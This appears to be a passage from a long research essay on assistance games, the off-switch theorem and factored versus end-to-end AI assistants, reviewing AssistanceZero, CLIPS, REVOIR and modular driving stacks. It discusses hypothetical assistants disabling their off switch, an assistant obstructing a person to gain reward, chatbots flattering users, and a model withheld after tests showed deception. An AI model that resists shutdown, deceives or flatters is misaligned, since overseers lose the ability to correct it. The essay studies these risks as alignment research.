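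Naming OaK's parts also isn't enough to make them inspectable. The agent invents its own features, so a person might find them as hard to read as MuZero's hidden states. The named parts also don't give the agent a reason to defer. It receives a reward, and it has no component for uncertainty about what reward a person would want it to pursue. The transition model predicts other people as part of the world, but Sutton said at MIT that truly modelling them is intractable because their minds are as complex as the agent's own. That limit applies to any assistant, however its designers arrange the parts, so even a well-trained human model will be a rough approximation.

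Sutton said on the Sequoia podcast that the field has no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that there was probably a counterexample. MuZero looks like one. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself. MuZero's model, which predicts one move at a time, is far from such a model.

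### Language models as a test case

Many people in AI treat large language models as the lesson's greatest success, which would put end-to-end assistants on the winning side. Sutton has been more doubtful. He told Patel in 2025 that these models use massive computation but also have lots of human knowledge put into them, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. In 2026 he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because training on the internet let them scale enormously but the internet is finite. In his MIT lecture that May, he said of the outcome that "we just have to see".

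Patel argued that a language model could be the starting point, with learning from experience added on top. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but objected that people who start from human knowledge have historically become locked into it, and more scalable methods have overtaken them. He offered the lock-in explanation as speculation about psychology, and it is weaker evidence than the four cases in his essay.

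If Sutton is right, the bitter lesson counts against today's end-to-end assistants too, and the systems that replace them might have separate learned parts. An assistant that never stops learning would also create a new problem for auditors, because the prior they read and approved before deployment could change during the first week of use.

### Many programs fit the same training

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has a different reason for doubting that assistance games will make advanced AI safe. He broadly agrees that they are a great framework, but he doesn't think they work as a solution if general AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. He would be much more enthusiastic if general AI looked likely to come from explicit hierarchical planning or search.

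His argument begins with deep learning, which searches a huge space of possible programs for one that performs well on the training objective. The intelligent thing is the resulting program, not the search. For the assistant to be safe in the way the theory describes, that program must itself reason like a player in an assistance game: it must maintain uncertainty about what humans want and reduce it by observing what they do. But developers don't design the program; they only constrain its behaviour on the training inputs. Many programs would satisfy that constraint, and only some of them reason about uncertain human goals. Shah adds that anyone who tries to make training select the right kind ends up recreating many of the problems that other alignment researchers already work on.

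The constraint can be very loose. Suppose an assistant can either defer to the human or not in each of 100 situations, and it chooses correctly in all 60 that training covers. The other 40 choices can still go either way, which leaves $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible patterns of behaviour. These patterns aren't equally likely, and training may strongly favour a sensible one, but a perfect score on the 60 doesn't show which one the assistant has learned.

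For example, one program might wait before a risky action because it treats a person's move to switch it off as evidence that the action is bad. Another might wait because, during training, people gave higher ratings to assistants that paused whenever a message contained the word "delete". The two could act identically throughout training, but if an equally destructive command doesn't contain that word, only the first program's reason for waiting still applies.

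Shah's argument doesn't depend on the price of computation or on whether end-to-end systems perform better. It also changes conclusion 6. A trained network might contain exactly the beliefs that the off-switch theorem requires, and the theorem would then apply to it, but developers wouldn't know that it did.

Sutton's view of training is surprisingly similar. He told Patel that when several solutions fit the problems a network has seen, nothing in gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights) makes it choose one that generalises well. In his account, researchers get good generalisation by adjusting the system until it works. Patel answered that coding models have become steadily better at choosing good designs when many would satisfy the specification. Repeated adjustment works when people can see the failure and try again. It is much less reassuring for deference,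 because the important failure may not happen until an assistant is able to disable its off switch.

Factoring the assistant reduces Shah's problem but doesn't remove it. If the human model is a separate network, developers can test it on thousands of recorded decisions without running the planner. If the planner receives only a belief about goals, it has fewer ways to pursue other goals. But training also finds the human model, and many different models will match the recorded decisions. If developers train the parts together, the leakage found in concept-bottleneck models could also occur between them.

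### Russell's case for understood parts

Russell's diagnosis is close to Shah's, but he concludes the opposite, that developers should change the technology. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) compared making today's systems safe to making the contents of an alien spaceship safe for humanity. He proposed "well-founded AI", which engineers would build from elements they understand, combined in ways they understand. They could then analyse the whole structure, as they do with an aeroplane or a nuclear power plant.

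One tool he suggests is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes down how uncertain quantities depend on each other and a general algorithm does the inference. His 2022 essay gives an example from the monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. The original model took only a few minutes to write, but the running system may construct representations with hundreds of thousands of random variables. This fits the bitter lesson better than a long list of expert rules does, because people supply a small structure and computation generates most of the representation. But scientists understand the physics of seismic waves much better than they understand why a person asks for help.

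Russell also argues that because people write in pursuit of goals, a system that learns to imitate their writing is likely to acquire something like those goals and pursue them for itself. This goes further than Shah's argument, which leaves open what kind of program training will produce. Russell's evidence in the talk was chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them. Those chatbots may have had an internal goal, but a model that only imitates romantic dialogue might write the same words.

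His statements in 2026 have been at least as critical. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him in February calling the training of language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". He said papering over the problem would not fix it. In October, after OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, he told The Information that perfectly aligning machines with people was unattainable, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview. These statements are consistent with his support for assistance games. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, he still recommends AI that is never completely certain of its goal.

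Russell also argues that scaling has hidden the limits of neural networks, which he calls circuits and considers much less expressive than programs. This part of his case is weaker. Four years after he predicted a swing back towards modular systems, according to the Stellar Moments summary, he was surprised that nearly everyone was still pursuing the same strategy. Later in 2026 he was discussing Anthropic's Fable 5, a model with cyberattack abilities that alarmed the US government. But his safety argument doesn't need scaling to fail, because understanding black boxes becomes more important if they keep getting more capable.

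The argument does need an alternative that works. Russell compares the AI industry to an aviation industry that chose to breed giant birds instead of building aeroplanes, and then complained that regulators wanted proof that the birds wouldn't eat the passengers. The comparison shows why a developer's choice of technology is no excuse for missing guarantees. But mechanical aeroplanes could already fly, whereas Russell conceded in 2024 that assistance-game systems weren't ready to replace ChatGPT or Gemini and were "still some distance away". Shah and Russell could agree about everything that happens inside a trained network and still disagree about whether to work on assistance games, because they might differ on how likely it is that parts people understand will catch up.

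### Why a developer might accept a performance cost

Premise 5 is too strong as it stands. Developers care about profit, reputation and the law as well as performance, and they may accept a weaker assistant if it lowers their expected losses. Let $G$ be the extra yearly profit from the better-performing assistant, $\Delta p$ the extra yearly chance that it causes a serious failure, $H$ the cost of that failure, and $s$ the share of the cost that the developer has to pay. On these terms alone, the developer should choose the safer assistant when

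$$G < \Delta p \cdot s \cdot H.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the better-performing assistant brings in an extra $100 million a year but adds a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion failure. If the developer pays for all of the damage, the added risk costs it $200 million a year on average, and the safer assistant is more profitable. If contracts and courts leave the developer paying for only a tenth of the damage, the risk costs it $20 million a year, and the better performer is more profitable. Liability rules can therefore change which assistant a developer chooses even when neither assistant improves.

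Customer demand could also favour inspectable parts, mainly where buyers can inspect them. A hospital might pay more for an assistant that lets staff check what it believes a patient wants. But many users can't tell whether an assistant understands their goals or only flatters them. Russell told ERR Novaator that training has made chatbots give people the answers they expect, even when those answers are false.

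Competition makes premise 5 more plausible. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, an account of a 2026 conversation with Russell, describes the heads of AI companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma in which each would be safer if all of them slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone. Two of them have said they would stop if everyone else did. Javed said on the Sequoia podcast that a new approach usually performs worse at first, and that the big laboratories are too locked into their products to accept that. He was talking about continual learning, but a factored assistant that starts out behind would face the same problem. His remark also weakens premise 2 as a forecast of what companies will sell, since even a method that scales better may not get the investment it needs.

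Developers sometimes hold back a capable system, and governments can intervene too. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Gilman writes that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release and lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Both cases count against premise 5, but in neither did a developer replace an end-to-end system with a factored one. A company whose model fails a safety test can retrain the same kind of network and try again.

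Regulation would favour understood parts only if it required evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. Russell wants something close to this. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, a September 2026 interview, he called for non-negotiable conditions that a system must meet before release, as aeroplanes and medicines must. He said European nuclear plants have to keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. Testing alone could hardly establish such a figure for an assistant. By a standard statistical rule, $n$ independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Reaching one in 10 million per year would take 30 million assistant-years without a failure, or 30 years of running a million copies. Even that is optimistic, because copies of the same network share its faults, so they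 aren't independent trials.

A strict regulator has a reason to ask for explicit components, because an analysis of them could cover situations that nobody has tested. The analysis would still rest on assumptions about people. For example, a proof that an assistant defers to a human who makes mistakes 20% of the time doesn't guarantee that it will defer to one who makes them half the time.

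## Assistants with explicit parts against assistants trained end to end

The bitter lesson predicts that factored assistants will fall behind, and a few research groups have now built some and compared them with end-to-end rivals. "Competitive" can mean at least four things in these comparisons:

- Task performance is how much the assistant actually helps.
- Training cost is the data and computation that developers spend before release.
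- Running cost is what each request takes afterwards, including the user's time.
- Generality is the range of tasks a design can handle without experts rebuilding it.

A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an assistant that needs no training but uses ten times as much computation per request might suit a hospital with a hundred users but be far too expensive for a company with a hundred million.

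### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. The two share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Both players get +1 for an action that brings the building one step closer to the blueprint and −1 for a wrong one. They can't talk, so the assistant has to work out the house from what the person builds and breaks.

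Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero to this game. AlphaZero's search relies on known rules, but here the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. The assistant's network therefore reads the history of play, $h$, and has four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head, $\pi(a_R \mid h)$, suggests the assistant's next action.
- The value head, $\hat V(h)$, estimates the total reward still to come.
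- The goal head, $\hat p(\theta \mid h)$, gives the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house.
- The human-action head, $\hat p(a_H \mid h)$, predicts what the person will do next.

The search simulates one future at a time. At each step it picks the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of that action in the simulations so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions that have high probability under the policy head. The search then draws a human action from the human-action head, computes the resulting state, and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. When it reaches a new state, the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the search updates $Q$ for every action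 on the path.

As a made-up example, suppose the goal head gives an empty location a 70% chance of stone and a 30% chance of staying empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the chance of stone were only 40%, the same action would be worth −0.2, and the search would favour another action.

During training, the assistant plays with a simulated person, choosing its actions by search, and the network then learns from the recorded play. The loss, averaged over time steps, is

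$$L = \lambda_1 D(\pi^{\text{MCTS}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda_2 (\hat V - G)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h) + \lambda_4 D(\hat p \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a_H \mid h).$$

$D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, $G$ is the reward that followed, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The first term makes the policy head imitate the search, and the second corrects the value head. The terms with logarithms penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true blueprint or to the action the person took. The remaining term keeps the goal head close to its earlier predictions so that it doesn't overfit to the houses it was trained on most recently. Without that term, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25.2% to 18.1% in a smaller test, although the margins of error, about five points each, overlap.

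AssistanceZero is only loosely a factored assistant in the Bayesian sense. It has no separate prior, and its human-action head doesn't take a goal as input, so that head can't supply the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The goal head maps the history directly to a belief about the goal. An auditor can read the belief, but can't look up which assumption about people made a particular action change it.

The main comparison was with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that learns which actions earn reward without using search or predicting what the person will do. The results below come from 1,000 games with a simulated person, on houses that didn't appear in training. Each PPO row adds a change to the row above it.

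| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

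Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the house and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The best of the PPO assistants was rewarded only for its own blocks, which reduced the noise but meant that it wasn't really playing an assistance game any more. An assistant with that reward could gain by stopping the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself, and the researchers warn that this could be dangerous.

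Giving the best PPO assistant a goal head as an extra training target reduced the share of the house it built from 7.2% to 2.8%. Predicting the goal seems to help only when the assistant uses the prediction to choose actions. But no experiment tested AssistanceZero without its goal head, and a search that predicted rewards directly, as MuZero's does, might have worked too.

The two methods were trained with different amounts of computation. According to the published settings, AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps of play, with 100 simulations before each action, while PPO trained on about 4.9 million steps without simulations. More computation might have improved PPO. The bitter lesson is about how methods improve as computation grows, and a comparison that trains each method with only one amount of computation can't test that.

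### Imitation, and sixteen builders

Commercial assistants begin with imitation rather than PPO, so Laidlaw and colleagues also built a Minecraft version of that recipe. As their equivalent of pretraining, they fitted a model of human players to 18 recorded sessions, used it to generate 10,000 more, and trained a network that couldn't see the blueprint to predict the player's next action. They then fine-tuned the network to imitate an expert human assistant, choosing the best of 540 combinations of settings. With the simulated person, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house and the AssistanceZero assistant built 26.0%.

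AssistanceZero beat the imitation baseline by a large margin, but the baseline was weak. The expert's recordings covered only nine sessions, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of varied human writing before fine-tuning. The baseline also lacked the reinforcement learning from human ratings that commercial assistants receive after imitation training. The paper explains that such ratings would be hard to collect here, since more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is unclear how a person should judge whether stepping left is more helpful than moving up.

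Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order and without being told which assistant was which. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke a block or two, it would break the rest of the extra blocks itself. The sample is small, but most research on assistance games tests assistants only with simulated users.

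### The goal prediction after training

In the last row of the table, the assistant took its actions straight from the policy head, and performance didn't fall (27.3% against 27.0%, well within the margin of error). Laidlaw and colleagues ran this test to show that AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation at test time.

The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to read the assistant's goals. Training needed the goal head, because the search used it to estimate rewards and the policy head learned by imitating the search. After training, the policy head can act without it. The two heads share most of the network, but neither receives the other's output, so with the search off, an engineer could delete the goal head without changing any action. The goal head is then like the kitchen robot's screen that reads "soup 69%" while the robot follows a script. It may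 well be accurate, because the shared part of the network had to support both heads, but editing it would not change what the assistant does.

Switching the search back on restores some of the connection, since the search uses the goal head to score each simulated step. But the policy head still proposes actions, and the value head still adds an estimate that nobody can trace to particular blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues used only 20 simulations per action in their evaluations, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any moment, so with 20 simulations the policy head largely determines which ones the search evaluates.

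The search also multiplies the computation per action without measurably improving performance, so developers have a strong reason to remove it. Doing so would remove the only use of the readable goal prediction. The search may still be worth keeping, because this test used the same kind of simulated person that the assistant had trained with, and search might help more with people who behave differently.

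### CLIPS

People usually tell an assistant at least roughly what they want. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their words. For example, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but probably wants three of each to match the plates.

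CLIPS keeps the textbook structure that AssistanceZero lacks. Its prior gives every possible goal the same probability. Its human model assumes that the person makes a joint plan for both players, follows it with some noise, and sometimes describes a few of the planned steps. A language model estimates how likely the person's exact words would be if she had those steps in mind. After each action and utterance, the probability of a goal $g$ and a plan $\pi$ changes by

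$$P(g,\pi) \;\leftarrow\; P(g,\pi)\; P(u \mid s, \pi)\; P(a_H \mid s, \pi) \,/\, Z,$$

where $u$ is what she said, $a_H$ is what she did, $s$ is the situation and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that are still possible.

The formula deliberately leaves out the assistant's own actions. If it included them, an assistant that hadn't moved yet would treat its own inaction as part of the person's plan, conclude that she wants something that needs no help, and keep doing nothing. Because CLIPS has an explicit update rule, its designers could see this mistake in an equation and remove one term. In an end-to-end assistant, the same fault would show up only as unhelpful behaviour with no obvious cause.

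Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. It gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human participants. A version that used only the person's words scored 0.55, and one that used only her actions scored 0.31. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, scored 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. On 25 household problems, which GPT-4V wasn't tested on, CLIPS scored 0.63 and the version with only words scored 0.37.

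The comparison of CLIPS with the versions that lack words or actions is convincing because everything else was the same. The comparison with GPT-4V is much weaker evidence about end-to-end assistants. GPT-4V received written rules and a picture of the last frame, but no examples or training on the task. CLIPS received an exact description of the puzzle in a planning language, so it didn't have to work out from a picture where the doors were. GPT-4V is also several generations old.

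The explicit structure of CLIPS makes it less general. It lists every possible goal and updates the probability of each, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks down when there are too many goals, plans and commands. Someone also has to write the planning description for every new domain. CLIPS also can't ask a question, even when it is nearly certain to guess wrong.

### REVOIR

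REVOIR, released in September 2026, addresses both problems by putting a language model in every part. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe an assistant that writes out a handful of things the user might mean, in ordinary English, and gives each a weight. It then estimates whether asking a question is worth the trouble. It needs no training, and its hypothesis space is whatever the language model can think to write down. (What a short list of intents leaves out is a problem of its own.)

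Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the assistant gives the original a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3 (the numbers are invented), and an answer scores 1 if it fits what the user meant and 0 otherwise.

If the assistant names Gwenn at once, its expected score is 0.7. If it first asks "The original or the remake?", the reply tells it which film the user means, and its expected score is 1. Subtracting 0.1 for the user's effort in reading the question and replying leaves 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure the user meant the original, its expected score for answering at once would be 0.95, so it should answer without asking. This is the same comparison as in the off-switch game, with a question in place of the switch.

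Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, also at a cost of 0.1. Answering at once succeeds 70% of the time, and the rest of the time leads to a correction followed by the right answer:

$$V_{\text{act}} = 0.7 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.97.$$

This is higher than the 0.9 from asking, so the assistant should answer first and let the user object. Answering first works here because a mistake does little harm. If the assistant were choosing which of two folders to delete, a correction afterwards would come too late.

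Many systems ask the question that would most reduce their uncertainty, which can waste the user's time. For example, the assistant could ask whether the user means the black-and-white print of the 1947 film or the colourised one. The reply would narrow down what the user has in mind, but the answer is Gwenn either way, so asking wouldn't help. REVOIR wouldn't ask this question if its estimates were right.

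Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, using one language model to simulate the user and grade the final answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, when the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer. ReAct is a prompting method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each question or answer. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, so the token count measures running cost.

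| Method | Questions asked | Correctness (0 to 1) | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | – |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.451 | – |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 2,600 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 10,600 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 21,500 |
| Best of 20 ReAct samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 73,900 |
| Model shown the true answer | 0 | 0.619 | – |

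REVOIR's main advantage here is that it asks fewer questions. On the smallest budget, it was about as accurate as ReAct while asking half as many questions, but it used four times as many tokens, or 8 billion more over a million conversations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the developer cares more about users' time or the computing bill.

Apart from the model that saw the answer, a general method that used a lot of computation scored highest, as we would expect from the bitter lesson, but I'm wary of reading much into this.

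 Taking 15 samples gave a lower score than taking 10, and when users could correct the assistant, 20 samples did worse than five.

With larger models (Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini), REVOIR was more accurate than every version of ReAct when the first answer ended the conversation. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason more didn't make it better at deciding when to ask questions. Above the "low" reasoning setting, it asked very few, and its accuracy rose and fell without a clear pattern.

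When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with the small Llama model asked fewer questions at every word budget, as expected from the worked example. Total interruptions, including corrections, also fell at every budget except the smallest, where they rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

The other test used a simulated kitchen, where an assistant makes breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. These are the results for users whose preferences didn't appear in any training data or examples. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

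| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, weights on whole sets of preferences | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, a probability for each preference | 49.5–51.0% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, whole sets, with other users' profiles as examples | 48.0–50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, a probability for each preference, with the same examples | 55.8–56.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
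| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

An explicit belief wasn't enough on its own. Without examples of other users' profiles, REVOIR did no better than ReAct when each candidate was a complete set of preferences. It did much better with a separate probability for each preference, which lets it ask about milk without guessing the person's other preferences. Adding the profiles also helped, and even the version that weighed complete sets then beat ReAct by at least 11 points, though ReAct wasn't given any profiles.

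REVOIR's 13-point lead over the fine-tuned assistant is impressive, since that assistant had trained on other users' preferences and REVOIR only saw some in its prompt. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask along the way. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other assistants' scores from the benchmark's original paper instead of rerunning those assistants, and newer training methods might do better.

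### How much of REVOIR can an auditor trust?

An auditor can read REVOIR's candidate intents in English, see their numerical weights, and check the simple rule that compares the value of asking with the value of acting. But in the experiments, one language model proposed the intents, weighted them, simulated the user's replies, wrote the questions and answers, and estimated how good each answer would be. If that model is bad at predicting what some kind of user wants, it may fail to list the right intent and also fail to generate the reply that would have revealed it. Developers could use a different model for each part, but nobody has yet shown how much this would help.

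The answer can also bypass the belief, as in any chain of language-model calls whose last call sees the original conversation. The last call does see it in the factual-question test, so the answer can follow an intent that the list ranks low or leaves out. The weights influence the decision to ask much more than they influence the final answer.

The weights aren't quite probabilities either. In that test, the model scored each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted the conversation, with 5 meaning that the user's replies counted neither for nor against it, and the program divided each score by the total. If one of five intents scores 10 and the other four score 5, the first gets a weight of only 10/30, however strong the evidence for it is. An assistant with weights like these may ask too often, which is safer than asking too rarely, but the off-switch result depends on calibrated uncertainty,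 which these scores don't provide.

The simulated users were imperfect too. Nine people read transcripts and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations, but on only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user had rejected the answer. Real people seem easier to satisfy, so a test with simulated users may exaggerate how much clarification people need. When people preferred one of two answers, their choice matched the automatic grader's in 41 of 57 cases.

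The grader also rewarded the easier strategy of covering several meanings in one answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning, beat all the interactive methods that used the same model this way. Asked about Santa, it named actors from five film and television versions of the story. The user spends a few extra seconds reading but doesn't have to answer any questions, so this may be the best of the assistants for simple facts. The strategy wouldn't work for breakfast, where the assistant has to choose one kind of milk.

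### Training a model to ask

The fine-tuned alternatives in those tests were fairly weak. One of them, STaR-GATE, has a model practise conversations with simulated users and then trains it on the ones that made a good final response more likely, which is close to self-play. The trained model satisfied about 34% of preferences in the kitchen, no more than the same model without this training. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention but didn't test CollabLLM, a 2025 method that simulates how a conversation would continue after a reply and rewards replies that lead to good results without wasting the user's time.

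Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, offer a stronger example. They begin with a very detailed description of an image and split it into separate details, each with an importance weight and a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?" They hide some of the details and rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter language model, questions a simulated user who knows the full description, and then writes its own description of the image. Its reward is the share of the hidden details that it recovered:

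$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} w_i\, \chi_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} w_i}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the weight of detail $i$, and $\chi_i$ is 1 if the assistant's description passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the hidden details are a red car (weight 0.9), a cat on the left (0.6) and a wooden table (0.3). An assistant that can ask only one question recovers half of the missing value by asking about the car and a sixth by asking about the table. With enough practice, it should learn to ask about the kinds of detail that usually matter most.

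In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match reference images significantly better than the same model did before training, with fewer questions, less time and lower cost. This end-to-end result is better evidence about real users than REVOIR has, but a comparison of one model before and after training doesn't show which of the two approaches would perform better.

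Pranav M R and colleagues start from the same value-of-information formula as REVOIR. REVOIR estimates the value of each question during the conversation, while they train a network to ask good questions without calculating their value. The trained network needs less computation to run but is harder to adjust. A REVOIR user can say how many words she is willing to read and write, and the assistant recalculates. The network can adapt to her only if its training included similar users, so Pranav M R and colleagues included simulated users with different amounts of patience.

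As with AssistanceZero, the training program holds an exact list of what the user wants, with weights, but the finished assistant does not. An auditor could examine the list to see which goals the assistant practised on, but that wouldn't reveal what it infers about a new user.

The finished system has one readable part, the description that the assistant writes before the image generator runs. A user can edit "red car" to "blue car", and the picture should change. This check is useful and adds almost no work, because the image generator needs a written prompt anyway. But the description contains only a single best guess. If the assistant gave green the same probability as red, the description wouldn't show it, and the argument for deference depends on that uncertainty.

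As future work, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models through assistance games in a similar way. One model would act as a person with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. The assistant would then gain by looking for bugs the user hasn't noticed, but not by convincing the user that broken code works. If the trained model acted directly, as AssistanceZero's policy head can, it might have better incentives but no belief that a person could inspect.

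### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant could also avoid the question of what someone wants and simply try to give them more options. Researchers measure this with empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. In its basic form,

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $A$ is the person's action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is the situation that results, and $I$ is how much information one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach. Someone who can get to two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment, and if the assistant unlocks doors until she can get to eight, she has 3 bits.

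Maximising empowerment sometimes leads to the same choice as inferring a goal. In one of the CLIPS puzzles, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. An assistant that maximised empowerment would probably open the same door without considering which gem she wanted. But if she had already said she wanted the blue gem, and a closer door led only to that gem, the empowerment-maximising assistant would have no reason to prefer the closer door.

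Finishing a task also tends to remove options. Once vegetables become soup, they can't become salad, so an assistant that optimized only for keeping options open would leave them on the counter. In the Minecraft game, the person can already build any house she likes, so empowerment gives the assistant little reason to place a block where her blueprint needs one. None of the comparisons above included an empowerment-based assistant, but the approach seems better suited to opening doors and clearing obstacles than to completing a specific task.

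An assistant that tries to preserve and expand a person's options is appealing for safety because it doesn't need a list of goals, which could leave out the one that matters. It also has some reason to leave its off switch working, because the switch is one of the person's options. In the off-switch theorem, the assistant leaves the switch working because it treats the person's decision to press it as evidence that the assistant is doing harm. An assistant that counts options doesn't make that inference, and it might disable the switch if doing so opened up enough other options. An auditor would therefore need to inspect how the assistant counts options, and whether it gives the ability to stop it more weight than a minor ability such as rearranging furniture.

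## Explicit components in driving, programming and reasoning systems

Companies have tried both designs in driving, competitive programming and mathematical reasoning, at far larger scale than the Minecraft house and simulated breakfast tests. In each field, engineers dropped some of the explicit parts they began with and kept others. None of these systems plays an assistance game, since a driverless car gets its destination from the passenger and a contest problem specifies what a correct program must do. They therefore provide little evidence about learning what someone wants, but they show which explicit parts engineers keep when a lot of money depends on performance.

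### The modular driving stack

The traditional design for a self-driving car is a chain of modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Perception turns the data into a list of objects and lanes, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking.

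If such a car brakes hard on an empty road, an engineer can see from the outputs that the perception module detected a pedestrian who wasn't there, and fix that module. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) adds that fixed interfaces let engineers check each module against its own specification and replace one without rechecking the whole car.

Passing only explicit outputs between components loses information. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a label. It might give a shape on the road a 60% chance of being a plastic bag and a 40% chance of being a cat. If it passes on only "plastic bag", the planner can't take the possible cat into account and slow down. Hu (2025), an engineer at the driverless-car company Motional, gives information loss as one reason for replacing a rule-based planner with a learned one.

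Checking modules separately also stops working when they depend on each other. Whether another driver gives way depends partly on whether the car pulls out, so the prediction and the plan depend on each other. Ullrich and colleagues report that a car drives more aggressively when its predictions take its own plan into account, and more passively when they ignore it. Researchers are therefore connecting the two modules in both directions. But then the planner might pull out because the predictor predicts that the other driver will brake, while the predictor predicts braking because the planner is pulling out. The car can then do something dangerous even though every value passed between the modules is permissible. In the full assistance game, an assistant's planner and its model of the human can form the same loop.

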